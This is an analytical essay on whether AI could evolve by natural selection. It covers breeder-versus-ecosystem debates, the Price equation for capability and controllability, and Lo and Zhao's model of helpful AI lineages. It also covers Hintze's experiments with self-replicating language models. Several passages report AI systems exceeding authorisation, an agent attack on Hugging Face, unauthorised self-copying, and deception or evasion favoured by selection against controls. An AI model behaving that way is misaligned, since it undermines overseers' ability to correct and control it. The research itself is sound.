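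Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. An army could breed AI weapons for deadliness while keeping full control of their reproduction, much as people have bred some dogs to fight. They also allow that AI systems might direct their own evolution, and argue that this wouldn't be blind selection either. That is true, but dogs became friendly because people wanted friendly dogs. If AI systems did the choosing, selection would have foresight but might not serve people at all.

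### "Selfish" replicators and selfish behaviour

When Dawkins called genes selfish, he meant that one can understand evolution by imagining that genes are trying to copy themselves. He did not mean that they produce selfish animals. A worker bee dies when she stings an intruder, but she protects relatives that carry many of the same genes, so genes for this unselfish behaviour spread.

Model weights can be "selfish" in the same sense as genes. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model, one that admits 90% of its mistakes and one that admits 40%, and builds its next ten models from the franker one. The franker version's weights have spread and the other's have died out, and the ten new models tend to admit their mistakes. Any weights that get copied are selfish in this sense, so this kind of selfishness doesn't predict how a model treats people.

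Boudry and Friederich apply the replicator's point of view to cocker spaniels. People's liking for floppy ears already explains the ears, so they think it adds nothing to say that spaniel genes manipulate breeders by producing irresistibly cute dogs, though they don't consider the claim false. The replicator's point of view becomes useful when nobody is choosing the traits.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object, asking in a passage that Boudry quotes "who was controlling whom" when people bred sugar beet for more sugar or cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating ingredient. Cannabis is a better example than the spaniel, because a buyer may be worse off for getting what he wants. But the grower's wish for profit and the buyer's wish for a stronger drug explain the high THC without any mention of the plant's genes. GPT-4o's flattery can be explained in the same way, since users rewarded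 it, and some were probably worse off as a result. A breeder can produce a harmful trait even if neither the trait nor the plant or model carrying it has any purposes of its own.

An AI might work out which traits people are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes its conclusion, since an AI with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish. Their reply works against stories in which a scheming AI outwits its breeders from the start, but not against deception without a motive. A moth's markings can evolve because they fool predators, even though the moth has no motive to deceive. If testers approve models that seem honest, selection will favour any habit that makes a model seem honest, including some that mislead the testers.

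Boudry and Friederich add that this would count as Darwinian only if the deception built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no good reason to expect that. But even one version that passes its tests for the wrong reasons may be a serious problem for a developer.

Behaviour that looks selfish could also arise without selection. According to the argument from "instrumental convergence", an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it can't reach the goal once it is switched off. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry objects that this argument relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. Even if he is right about evolution, he needs a separate answer to this argument.

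### Evolvable AI

The dispute moved to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think it may soon emerge. In their subtitle, they warn of a "new major transition in evolution", a phrase biologists use for changes on the scale of the origin of many-celled life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

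Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Müller and colleagues' examples of ecosystems include Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody specifies what the programs should evolve into, and parasites have evolved among them, followed by parasites of those parasites. Tierra runs in a sealed environment, so the parasites can infect only other programs in the simulation.

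Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring, partly because AI has so many selectors. Anyone can copy and modify a model with published weights, and hobbyists, customers and criminals want different things. They say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry counts many human selectors as breeders too, and adds that their varied tastes should make it less likely that all AI evolves towards one selfish type.

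Boudry is right that many people making choices isn't blind selection. But variety in their preferences protects only against traits that some of them dislike. Dogs differ greatly in size and coat, yet most breeds are tame because nearly every owner wanted that. If nearly every customer wants an AI agent that finishes its tasks whatever gets in the way, agents could converge on stubbornness even if people use them for many different things.

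The objection about control is more serious. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that farmers bred animals and plants for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control their reproduction. For example, a sheep with better wool is no harder to confine. Developers, by contrast, select AI for cognitive ability, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving people and escaping control.

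Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for cognitive ability for decades. These computers now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than before.

The Price equation shows what this disagreement turns on. Let x be a model's capability and c its controllability, meaning how reliably people can correct it or stop it. Suppose fitness rises by a for each extra unit of capability and by b for each extra unit of controllability. If descendants inherit controllability unchanged, the average changes by

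Δc̄ = [a Cov(x, c) + b Var(c)] / w̄

Here Var(c) is the variance of controllability in the population, and w̄ is average fitness. The first term in the brackets is the side effect of selecting for capability, and the second is the effect of selecting for control directly. If more capable versions tend to be harder to control, the covariance is negative. With a covariance of −0.5, a variance of 1 and a = 1, controllability falls if b is less than 0.5, which means that developers value control less than half as much as capability.

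For chess computers, the covariance is about zero, because a program that can only choose chess moves has no way to resist its owner. That may not hold for agents that use computers on people's behalf. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to stop before a task was finished, and Rai reported that it also tended to go beyond what people had authorised. This is consistent with a negative covariance, although one model is very little evidence. OpenAI shelved the planned release partly because of this behaviour, which is an example of selection for control.

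Müller and colleagues are therefore right that the analogy with sheep can fail, and Boudry is right that capability alone doesn't make a system uncontrollable. The outcome depends on the covariance and on how much weight developers give to control, and neither side has measured these.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, imperfect control can also backfire. Attempts to control evolving AI would select for systems that can evade the controls, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If 1% of a population can evade a purge, and each purge removes 90% of the ordinary members but only 10% of the evaders, about 88% of the survivors after three purges are evaders.

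Attempts to control AI systems can select for evasive ones, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, only if the systems that survive are the ones that reproduce. A developer that finds an evasive model can go back to an older version, which a doctor can't do with a patient's resistant bacteria. OpenAI went back to an older version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after an update made the model sycophantic. The comparison with antibiotics therefore fits systems that copy themselves outside anyone's control much better than a company's own models, at least while the company can recognise the evasive ones.

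### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry sent PNAS a shorter version of his objections. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but called the assessment of how close it is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should prepare for the worst that experts think possible. They appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

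In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that people who apply the precautionary principle count the risks of a new technology but overlook the harm of doing without it. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear energy, which prolonged the use of more harmful fuels, and for the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots that the disease itself caused more often. He grants that truly catastrophic risks may deserve a special rule. These arguments concern what to do while nobody is sure whether selection makes AI selfish, and they don't help settle that question. Boudry is also closer to the principle's supporters on policy than his tone suggests, since he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

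The best argument in the reply by Müller and colleagues is that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its "phenotype", or outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If customers then give it ten million tasks, they can expect about a hundred disasters.

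Boudry answers, as he and Friederich did before, that breeders never needed to understand heredity. This answer doesn't address the rare failures. A breeder who misjudges a puppy has one dangerous dog, but a developer who misjudges a model may have thousands of running copies with the same fault.

The two sides also disagree about whether current models have goals of their own. Müller and colleagues say that deception gives an AI leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training. They also say that some systems have already copied themselves without authorisation, which they think could allow uncontrolled evolution. Boudry thinks that models only appear to deceive, because they imitate text by people who deceived. He distinguishes the lasting drives of an evolved animal from the narrow, temporary goals of a program. He says that without a request, AI systems will "just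 sit there impassively until the end of time".

Boudry's distinction is useful, but AI systems no longer just wait for orders. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while working on a task, and nobody had asked them to attack it. The attack shows that AI systems can cause harm while pursuing a temporary goal, without the kind of selfishness that the dispute is about. It isn't evidence of an evolved drive to survive, so it doesn't support Hendrycks's argument.

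A letter that PNAS published on 10 July tries to make the disagreement easier to settle. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators can't use it without something to measure. They propose checking each AI system for five properties:

- It can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions.
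- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or rewriting its own code.
- Rewards, benchmarks, user engagement or the need to avoid removal favour some variants over others.
- It has access to the outside world, for instance through a browser or cloud computers.

They would also have developers keep records of descent for prompts, memories and merged models as well as weights, and forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Their central question is whether a system can become a lineage.

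Asking this about each system is more useful than asking whether AI as a whole is domesticated, because the answer can differ between systems. A fixed model that answers questions has few of the five properties. The Darwin Gödel Machine has most of them, but Zhang and colleagues decided how its parents were selected. The "seeds" that bring out Spiral Personas are harder to classify. Their text persists, users and chatbots rewrite it, and people's interest affects which versions spread. Users do the copying, so an inspector who examined only the AI system could miss all this.

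## When helping people favours an AI lineage

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Hendrycks expects selection to favour AI that acts against people, and Boudry answers that people do the selecting. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) test Butler's idea with a mathematical model of when selection would favour AI that helps people even though helping slows its own copying. They conclude that dependence on people isn't enough, because people also have to support helpful AI more than other AI.

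### Helpers and self-directed instances

In the model, an instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. A lineage is a set of instances with the same inherited tendency to help people. Each cycle of training and deployment lasts between three months and a year, and goes like this:

1. Each instance either helps people, for example by providing a public-health service, or is *self-directed* and spends everything it earns on making more copies. Helping costs a fraction c of those earnings. The lineage's inherited tendency sets the share of instances, f, that help.
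2. In a normal cycle, self-directed instances leave more copies because they don't pay this cost.
3. In some cycles, with probability p, a fault in shared weights, power or infrastructure takes down every instance at once.
4. After a failure, people restore each helper with probability s and each self-directed instance with probability 1 − s. The lineage may also restore some instances without people.
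5. The restored instances or new copies start the next cycle with the same tendency to help.

In Lo and Zhao's model, "aligned" describes only what the helpers do. Nothing in the model depends on the helpers' intentions, and a lineage benefits only in the sense that it leaves more copies.

Helping can make people better off without giving the helpful lineage any advantage. Suppose helpers multiply by 2 in a normal cycle and self-directed instances by 3. The helpers' work makes people richer, and those people build 10% more data centres, which every lineage can use. The two rates rise to 2.2 and 3.3, but the ratio of helpers to self-directed instances still falls by a third each cycle. Restoration aimed at helpers can give their lineage an advantage, because an instance has to help to get the full benefit.

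### Growth over many cycles

As with Harris's lineage exponent, a lineage's long-run success depends on a geometric mean. Lo and Zhao work with the logarithm, following an earlier model by Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*:

I(f) = (1 − p) log G_normal(f) + p log G_failure(f)

G is the factor by which the whole lineage multiplies in each kind of cycle. In the long run, selection favours the share of helpers that makes I largest.

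For an invented case, let 80% of cycles be normal, with helpers multiplying by 2 and self-directed instances by 3. In the other 20%, a shared failure multiplies helpers by 1, because people restore them, and self-directed instances by only 0.05. Five typical cycles contain four normal ones and one failure. Starting from 100 instances, three lineages would grow as follows:

| Lineage | Factor in a normal cycle | Factor in a failure | Instances after five cycles |
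|---|---|---|---|
| No helpers | 3 | 0.05 | 405 |
| 56% helpers | 2.44 | 0.58 | About 2,060 |
| All helpers | 2 | 1 | 1,600 |

The lineage without helpers grows 81-fold in the four normal cycles, then loses 95% of its instances. The mixed lineage grows more slowly but loses much less. To find the best mix, set the slope of I to zero:

0.8/(3 − f) = (0.2 × 0.95)/(0.05 + 0.95f)

This gives f = 0.53/0.95, or about 56%.

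After a single cycle, the expected number of copies would be 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 2.41 for each self-directed instance and 1.8 for each helper. Like insurance, helping lowers the average return but prevents a loss that would take many good cycles to make up.

If self-directed instances recovered at 0.8 instead of 0.05, a lineage without helpers would grow from 100 instances to 6,480 in five cycles, compared with 1,600 for the all-helper lineage, and the best share of helpers would be zero. The calculation is the same whether people restore self-directed instances by mistake or the instances restore themselves. With these numbers, selection stops favouring any helpers once self-directed instances recover at about 0.43.

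The mixed lineage does well only because its instances act independently. If they all made the same choice in each cycle, selection would favour either helping every time or never helping. In the invented case, helping every time would win as long as self-directed instances recovered at less than 16/81, or about 0.20. Lo and Zhao find that acting together generally makes helping harder to sustain. This is a concern for AI because instances with the same weights may well respond alike to similar situations.

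### How accurate and how necessary human support must be

If people offer restoration but no rewards in normal cycles, the best share of helpers is

f* = p/c − (1 − p) [(1 − s) + h_A/h_H] / (2s − 1)

The share is zero if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1. h_H is the number of instances that people add for each one they choose to restore, and h_A is the number that each instance leaves after a failure without human help. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance, which rises when failures are more common and falls when helping takes more resources. The rest of the formula deducts the protection that self-directed instances get anyway. In the invented case, p/c is 0.60 and the deduction is 0.04.

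When failures are rarer, selection favours helping only under demanding conditions. If 2% of cycles bring a failure and helping reduces earnings by 10%, the share of helpers can't exceed 20%, however accurately people choose which instances to restore. When the lineage can't restore itself at all, selection favours helping only if people restore helpers more than 85.5% of the time and self-directed instances less than 14.5%. Even when people choose perfectly, helping disappears once the lineage's own capacity to restore instances reaches about a fifth of the human capacity, so selection can stop favouring helpers while people still do most of the restoring.

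Rewards in normal cycles can achieve much more. If people give an instance they favour a reward worth a fraction B of its normal yield, selection favours helping by every instance when

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

For example, if people reward 90% of helpers and 10% of self-directed instances, the difference is 80 percentage points. A reward of 12.5% then gives helpers an average advantage of 10%, which offsets a 10% cost of helping. Lo and Zhao compare this with Hamilton's rule in biology, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. Under that rule, helping relatives spreads when the benefit, multiplied by how closely related they are, exceeds the cost.

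### How AI could come to depend less on people

A lineage can also spend its earnings on restoring itself. With a 5% chance of failure, a 10% cost of helping, 95% accuracy and human capacity of 1 per restored instance, each unit of earnings spent on helping brings 0.9/0.1 = 9 extra units of restoration. If a unit spent on self-restoration yields less than that, selection favours about 45% helping and no investment in self-restoration. Above that threshold, the best share of helpers drops straight to zero, and the lineage still spends earnings on insurance against failure but no longer provides people with a service in return.

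Growth in the number of instances can have a similar effect without any new technology. Suppose that after a failure people can add 1,000 instances in total, and that each existing instance leaves an average of 0.01 instances without their help. With 1,000 instances, people add 1 per instance, a hundred times what the lineage can produce alone. With 20,400, they add only about 0.05 per instance. At that size, selection no longer favours helping if 2% of cycles bring a failure, helping lowers fitness by 10% and people choose perfectly.

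If the AI population can keep growing without people, this loss is permanent. Otherwise, failures limit its size, and helping may return when the population shrinks. Dilution applies better to scarce engineers and hardware than to software, because one patch for a fault in shared weights can repair any number of copies. Lo and Zhao make this assumption elsewhere in the paper.

### Why people may stop discriminating

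People have to find out which AI systems help before they can favour them, and this takes time and money. Suppose those who check choose correctly 95% of the time and everyone else chooses at random. With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping, about 79% of people have to check before selection favours any helpers.

People who don't check save themselves the effort and may still benefit from helpful AI. If everyone benefits equally, people who check always do worse than people who don't, and in the model they eventually disappear. If people who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but it may need to be common already, because a few people checking don't change the AI enough to make up for their effort.

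Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited human trait that spreads through differences in population growth. That is an odd way to describe how people choose software, and the process would be slow. But the incentive to skip checks could change behaviour much faster through imitation, since a business that skips expensive checks can undercut competitors that don't. A government could avoid the problem by paying for evaluation out of taxes. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out such institutions and recommend creating them.

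People can also penalise AI they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao show that when those judgments are imperfect, penalties that are too strong can favour AI that only appears to help or that avoids human control. Even when penalties produce genuine helpers, those helpers may not last after people lift the penalties. If helping makes a lineage 5% smaller each cycle relative to a self-directed one, and people then restore AI whether or not it helps, the ratio of the helping lineage's size to the self-directed one's falls over 50 cycles to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its starting value.

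### How much help is enough?

Selection may favour some helping but less than people need. In Lo and Zhao's model of human population growth, helpers raise the growth rate, self-directed instances lower it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to this increase, the share of helpers that people need is

f_req = harm / (benefit + harm)

where harm and benefit are the effects of self-directed and helping activity on human growth. If they are equal, half the instances have to help, so the 56% in the invented case would be enough. If the harm is twice the benefit, two-thirds have to help, and 56% would be too little. When AI can also outgrow people without their support, a share that stays below the requirement drives the human population towards zero in the model.

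AI's dependence on people gives them some protection, even if it produces too few helpers. If AI can't restore itself and a smaller human population can restore less of it, human decline leaves AI more exposed to failures. AI's numbers then fall, it does less harm, and people can recover. In the model, AI that depends on people in this way can't drive them to extinction.

If AI can restore itself, chance may decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, in which the share of helpers began too low but rose as the human population grew. In 52% of the simulations, the share reached the required level within ten human generations. In one successful run, five failures in the first human generation slowed AI's growth while the human population grew. In an unsuccessful run, there was only one early failure, so AI grew faster and the human population began to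 decline before there were enough helpers.

Nobody has good estimates of the numbers that go into these results. Lo and Zhao therefore drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges that they considered illustrative, assuming that AI couldn't restore itself. They counted how often selection favoured enough helpers:

| Assumptions | Combinations with enough helpers |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4% |
| More frequent failures | 11.9% |
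| More accurate targeting | 10.4% |
| Cheaper helping | 20.1% |
| Fewer helpers needed | 5.5% |
| All four changes together | 99.7% |
| Baseline with a 20% reward in normal cycles | 36.4% |

These percentages depend on the ranges that Lo and Zhao chose, so they are not probabilities of human survival. The useful finding is that the result is very sensitive to those choices. Giving AI even a tenth of people's restoration capacity eliminated helping in 95% of the baseline combinations.

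The threat to survival also rests on the assumption that self-directed AI harms people. An AI system that spends all its profits on more copies of itself might use up electricity and land that people need. But it might also leave them largely unaffected, as many growing businesses do, in which case the human population wouldn't need a minimum share of helpers.

Even if the assumptions hold, selection could take a long time. In simulations where people first enforced helping and then stopped, the share of helpers typically took 12 to 45 human generations to come close to its long-run level. That is at least 300 years, during which people could change the conditions many times.

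### Peas, soybeans and their bacteria

Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a *mutualism*. Peas and soybeans have one with rhizobia, soil bacteria that live in small swellings on the plants' roots called nodules. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with carbon. Several strains usually share a plant, so a strain that provides no usable nitrogen could live off the plant while others use their resources to make it. Klein et al. (2022), in *Evolution of manipulative microbial behaviors*, describe this as a free-rider problem. Helpful AI lineages face the same problem when every lineage shares the benefits.

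Legumes partly solve it by giving less to unproductive nodules. Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, in *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism*, tested this by replacing the air around soybean roots with argon and oxygen, so that a normally cooperative strain had no nitrogen to convert. The plants still penalised the bacteria, so they were responding to what the bacteria produced rather than to which strain they were. Westhoek, Field and colleagues, in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, found that plants couldn't keep a non-fixing strain out at first but penalised its nodules later.

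Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) report in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* that the plants target nodules rather than individual strains. A strain that produces about 30% as much nitrogen as the best one had fewer nitrogen-fixing cells in its nodules when the plant also had the best strain than when the other strain produced none. But when a good strain and a useless one shared a nodule, the plant treated both alike. Customers may have a similar problem with AI developers. If they leave a company because one of its models is reckless, the company's careful models lose revenue too.

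Hosts can also become worse at discriminating. *Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions* describes a trial in which researchers grew six soybean varieties, spanning 60 years of breeding, with a mixture of effective and ineffective bacteria. Older varieties came closer to their full yield than newer ones. Kiers, Hutton and Denison (2007), in *Human selection and the relaxation of legume defences against ineffective rhizobia*, suggest that breeding in nitrogen-rich soil may have weakened the plants' defences. A plant with plenty of nitrogen loses little by feeding ineffective bacteria. Breeders may also have weakened these defences by accident while selecting for other traits, so the trial alone doesn't establish the cause.

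The comparison gives some grounds for optimism that humans can keep AI systems in check even if those systems evolve faster than we do. Lo and Zhao expect 25 to 120 AI cycles per human generation. The gap between rhizobia and their host plants is much larger. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* notes that the bacteria can divide every few hours, while most of these plants have one generation a year. Selfish mutants do arise among the rhizobia, but the plants can still keep them in check.

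The comparison with legumes is limited in two ways. A plant can adjust its support throughout a nodule's life, which is more like a reward in normal cycles than restoration after a rare disaster. The plant also gets the nitrogen from its own nodules, so it has a private reason to discriminate among them, whereas someone who checks whether an AI system is safe for strangers may get very little in return.

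### How people restore and fund AI today

AI systems do fail together. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026 (dpa-AFX, *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time*, 2026). Microsoft's cloud service was also having problems, which led to speculation about a common cause. On 23 November, errors affected many Claude models at once. Anthropic deployed a fix within 20 minutes, and service looked normal again after 78 minutes (IsAIDownNow, *Claude problems on 23 November 2026*, 2026).

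These outages weren't the kind of failure that matters in Lo and Zhao's model, because they interrupted instances without destroying the weights, and engineers had every reason to bring all the models back. Republic World's *Global AI Blackout* reported that most Claude models recovered before Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 during the September outage. Anthropic described error rates and a technical fix in its updates, and didn't suggest that engineers were restoring the most helpful models first. If restoration doesn't depend on behaviour, s is one half, and without targeted rewards, selection favours no helping at all. Lo and Zhao say they have no record of failures severe enough to estimate how often the relevant kind occurs.

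A developer's decision to withdraw a model is a closer match, because only some versions return. OpenAI did restore GPT-4o selectively, but partly for its warmth. Restoring models for that reason favours the ones people like, which may not be the ones that help them most. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra responded more directly to the model's behaviour. However, the company planned to keep the same base model for later versions, so a lineage can survive the rejection of one of its members.

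Funding in normal times probably matters more today than restoration. Customers pay for useful work every day, and developers use the revenue to run more instances and train new models. This revenue resembles the reward in Lo and Zhao's model, which can favour helping even if shared failures are very rare. For most paid work, helping brings in the revenue, so it involves no sacrifice for the lineage.

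The model's cost of helping applies better to benefits that customers don't pay for. A company might pay for an agent that finishes its work quickly, but not for the time the agent spends checking that it won't damage someone else's computers. Customers would then reward the agent that skips the check. Liability law could change this, as could a large buyer, such as a government, that required the check in its contracts.

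Developers also have more freedom than the lineages in the model, whose instances spend their own earnings. A company decides how to spend the money its AI systems earn, and it can use profits from one product to pay for safety checks on another. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out selection through the organisations that build AI.

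## How the units could change

For now, developers start the copies of their models, pay for the computers that run them, and choose which versions to keep. Selection would work differently if AI systems copied themselves without human help, or if people and AI reproduced together as one unit. Researchers have tested the first possibility on a small scale, while the second is still mostly theory.

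### What evolved in Tierra

In 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that did nothing except copy itself. He released it into Tierra, the simulation that Müller and colleagues give as an example of an ecosystem. Programs took turns using the processor. Random errors altered some of their instructions, and when memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest.

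Before long, a program with only 45 instructions appeared. It had lost the part that does the copying, and could reproduce only by running the copying instructions of a longer program nearby, its host. This parasite was short and therefore quick to copy, so it spread where hosts were common. Some hosts then became resistant. Others became hyperparasites. When a parasite ran their copying instructions, they took over its processor time and used it to copy themselves. Later, some programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats evolved that exploited them.

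A program in Tierra is both replicator and interactor, since the computer runs the same instructions that it copies. Parasites evolved, though nobody wanted them, because selection favoured any program that got itself copied. Ray also made this evolution easier by designing an instruction language in which a random change often leaves a working program. Most random changes to ordinary software break it. For AI to evolve like Tierra's programs, a model would have to make copies that differ from it and still work.

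### Language models that train their own offspring

Hintze tested whether language models can do this, in experiments reported in November 2026. A model could reproduce in at least five ways, which differ in what can vary and be inherited:

| How the model reproduces | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its weights file | The weights, exactly | None | Copying a file |
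| Writes a program that trains a new model on the program's own text | The text | Errors in writing the text | Training a small model |
| Copies its weights with random changes | The weights | The random changes | Copying a file |
| Teaches a new model from its own output | The program's text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing the text | Days of computing |
| Copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the training texts | One round of fine-tuning |

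Most of the experiments used the second way, with tiny models of between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights. Each generation went as follows:

1. A model receives a fixed prompt and writes out a text, which serves as its genome.
2. A sealed computer environment, which Hintze calls "the box", runs the text as a program.
3. The program builds a new network and trains it on that same text.
4. The box gives the new network the prompt, and whatever it writes is the genome of the next generation.

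The box supplies the hardware and the rules, much as a cell supplies a virus with what it needs to reproduce. It does not read or alter the genomes. Variation arises because a language model samples each character from a probability distribution and sometimes picks a wrong one.

The first model made exact copies of its genome about 70% of the time, and the errors in the other copies were all fatal. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one descendant, "ever" became "evs." in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same error, as did all 20 offspring of one of them, so the variation was heritable.

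To find out whether selection would improve the copying, Hintze started again with a deliberately poor copier, which reproduced its genome exactly only 5.5% of the time. Each generation had 100 models with equal computing budgets. A working model's number of offspring was

k = (B − C) / R, rounded down

where B is the budget, C is the cost of training the model, and R is the cost of producing one offspring. In trillions of arithmetic operations, the first model had B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1. It therefore produced 24 offspring, of which only one or two would be exact copies. The box drew the next 100 models at random from everyone's offspring, so a model could gain by being cheaper to train or by copying itself more accurately.

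Over 16 generations, the rate of exact copying rose to 92%. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited the same two mutations, which changed the training settings. Nobody chose these mutations, although Hintze had designed the part of the genome where they occurred so that errors there would do little damage.

An earlier trial failed because Hintze chose parents by how little training they needed, regardless of whether their offspring could reproduce. A mutant that hardly trained at all took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring were sterile, and the population died out in generation 18. Harris's point about lineages applies here, since the most successful model of its generation had no descendants beyond its immediate offspring.

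Hintze also followed single lines of descent that carried extra content. One line carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, but these did not affect which offspring continued the line. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of the facts, and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions. Another line carried instructions for a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and Hintze continued this line with the offspring that played best. By step 107, the model played perfectly.

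If AI systems reproduced with errors and without breeders, their helpfulness could be lost, as Hintze's facts were. Developers now preserve helpfulness by testing for it and rejecting models that lack it. Without developers, it would last only if it helped models get copied. A model that could keep itself running would need people's support less, which in Lo and Zhao's theory can remove selection for helping. But Hintze's facts changed through copying errors, and a model that copied its weights exactly would lose nothing.

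### Why exact copying takes over

Hintze tested the third way of reproducing by letting each model's program copy its weights and change a few at random. The experiment ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, and selection favoured models that played the block game well. The average score of the working models began at 50% and stalled at 57 to 60%. Most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying program. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out.

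Twelve populations at that rate stopped mutating instead. In each, nearly every working model had come to write the instruction for random changes as a comment, which the computer ignored, so their weights passed from parent to offspring unchanged.

Such a model takes over because mutations kill fewer of its offspring. Suppose two lines start at the same size and each model produces the same number of offspring, but mutations kill 10% of the offspring in the first line and none in the second. After 20 generations, the first line is about 12% as large as the second (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). It can catch up only if a useful mutation arises in it in time, and useful mutations are rare.

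Hintze tried to prevent this by giving a fitness of zero to any offspring identical to its parent. All 80 populations in that trial died out, either from harmful mutations or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

A line of exact copies has stopped evolving, but it can still spread, so an escaped model that copied itself perfectly could do great damage. People who study only whether AI can evolve would miss this danger, which doesn't depend on the escaped model becoming more selfish over time.

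### How far large models are from evolving by themselves

Large models fit none of the tested routes well. Hintze tested the fourth way by distilling a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. After training on two billion fragments of its parent's text, the child copied the genome almost perfectly, but on benchmarks it kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. The trend suggested that more training might never raise this share much above 41%, though the data were also consistent with steady improvement. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

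Computing time is a weaker obstacle than the loss of knowledge, which more graphics cards would not prevent. Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. A hundred cards could do it in 16 days.

The models that are easy to copy also can't write the program they need. Hintze asked other language models to write a self-replicating genome, and five of nine flagship models succeeded. The smallest model to succeed had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Hintze concludes that large, capable models "are not on this path", because too much is lost in teaching and copying the weights favours exact copies.

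That conclusion leaves out the fifth way, in which a model copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy. Hintze didn't test it, and knew of no system that inherits, varies and selects its training texts in this way, but it takes little compute and keeps most of what the parent learned. Hintze calls it "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution. It could still be evolution by natural selection under Lewontin's conditions, which don't restrict where variation comes from. Developers on Hugging Face already copy and fine-tune hundreds of thousands of models. In the fifth way, an AI system would do this itself, and its descendants would keep doing it.

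Official evaluations have measured whether models could copy themselves, which is only part of what evolution requires. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *RepliBench* that none of the five models it tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, although they could do many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. In December it reported success rates above 60% for two leading models. It thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed and had not seen a model spontaneously try to replicate. These results are at least about a year old, and newer models may do better.

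To show that large models were evolving without people, researchers would have to find copies that started further copies. These copies would also have to differ in ways that their descendants inherited and that affected how many descendants they left. An escaped copy of a weights file would be alarming, but it would meet none of these requirements until it had reproduced. The experiments usually cited as evidence that AI systems have already copied themselves involve exact copies of weights. Hintze thinks the secret spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because it needs so much computing power, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Tiny models are a nearer concern, and Hintze warns that someone could already breed a small replicator to exploit a security weakness.

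### How two cells became one

A unit of selection can also change when two things that used to reproduce separately start to reproduce together. Biologists call this an *evolutionary transition in individuality*. The best-known case with unrelated partners is the origin of complex cells, the kind that make up animals and plants. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, uses this case as a model for what might happen to people.

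Long ago, an archaeon engulfed a bacterium or was invaded by one. Archaea are single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. The two had previously multiplied on their own, but once the bacterium lived and divided inside the archaeon, neither could leave descendants without the other, and selection acted on the pair. The bacterium's descendants are now mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Because of this double ancestry, genes in the nucleus resemble those of living archaea, while genes in mitochondria resemble those of bacteria (Rainey, 2023).

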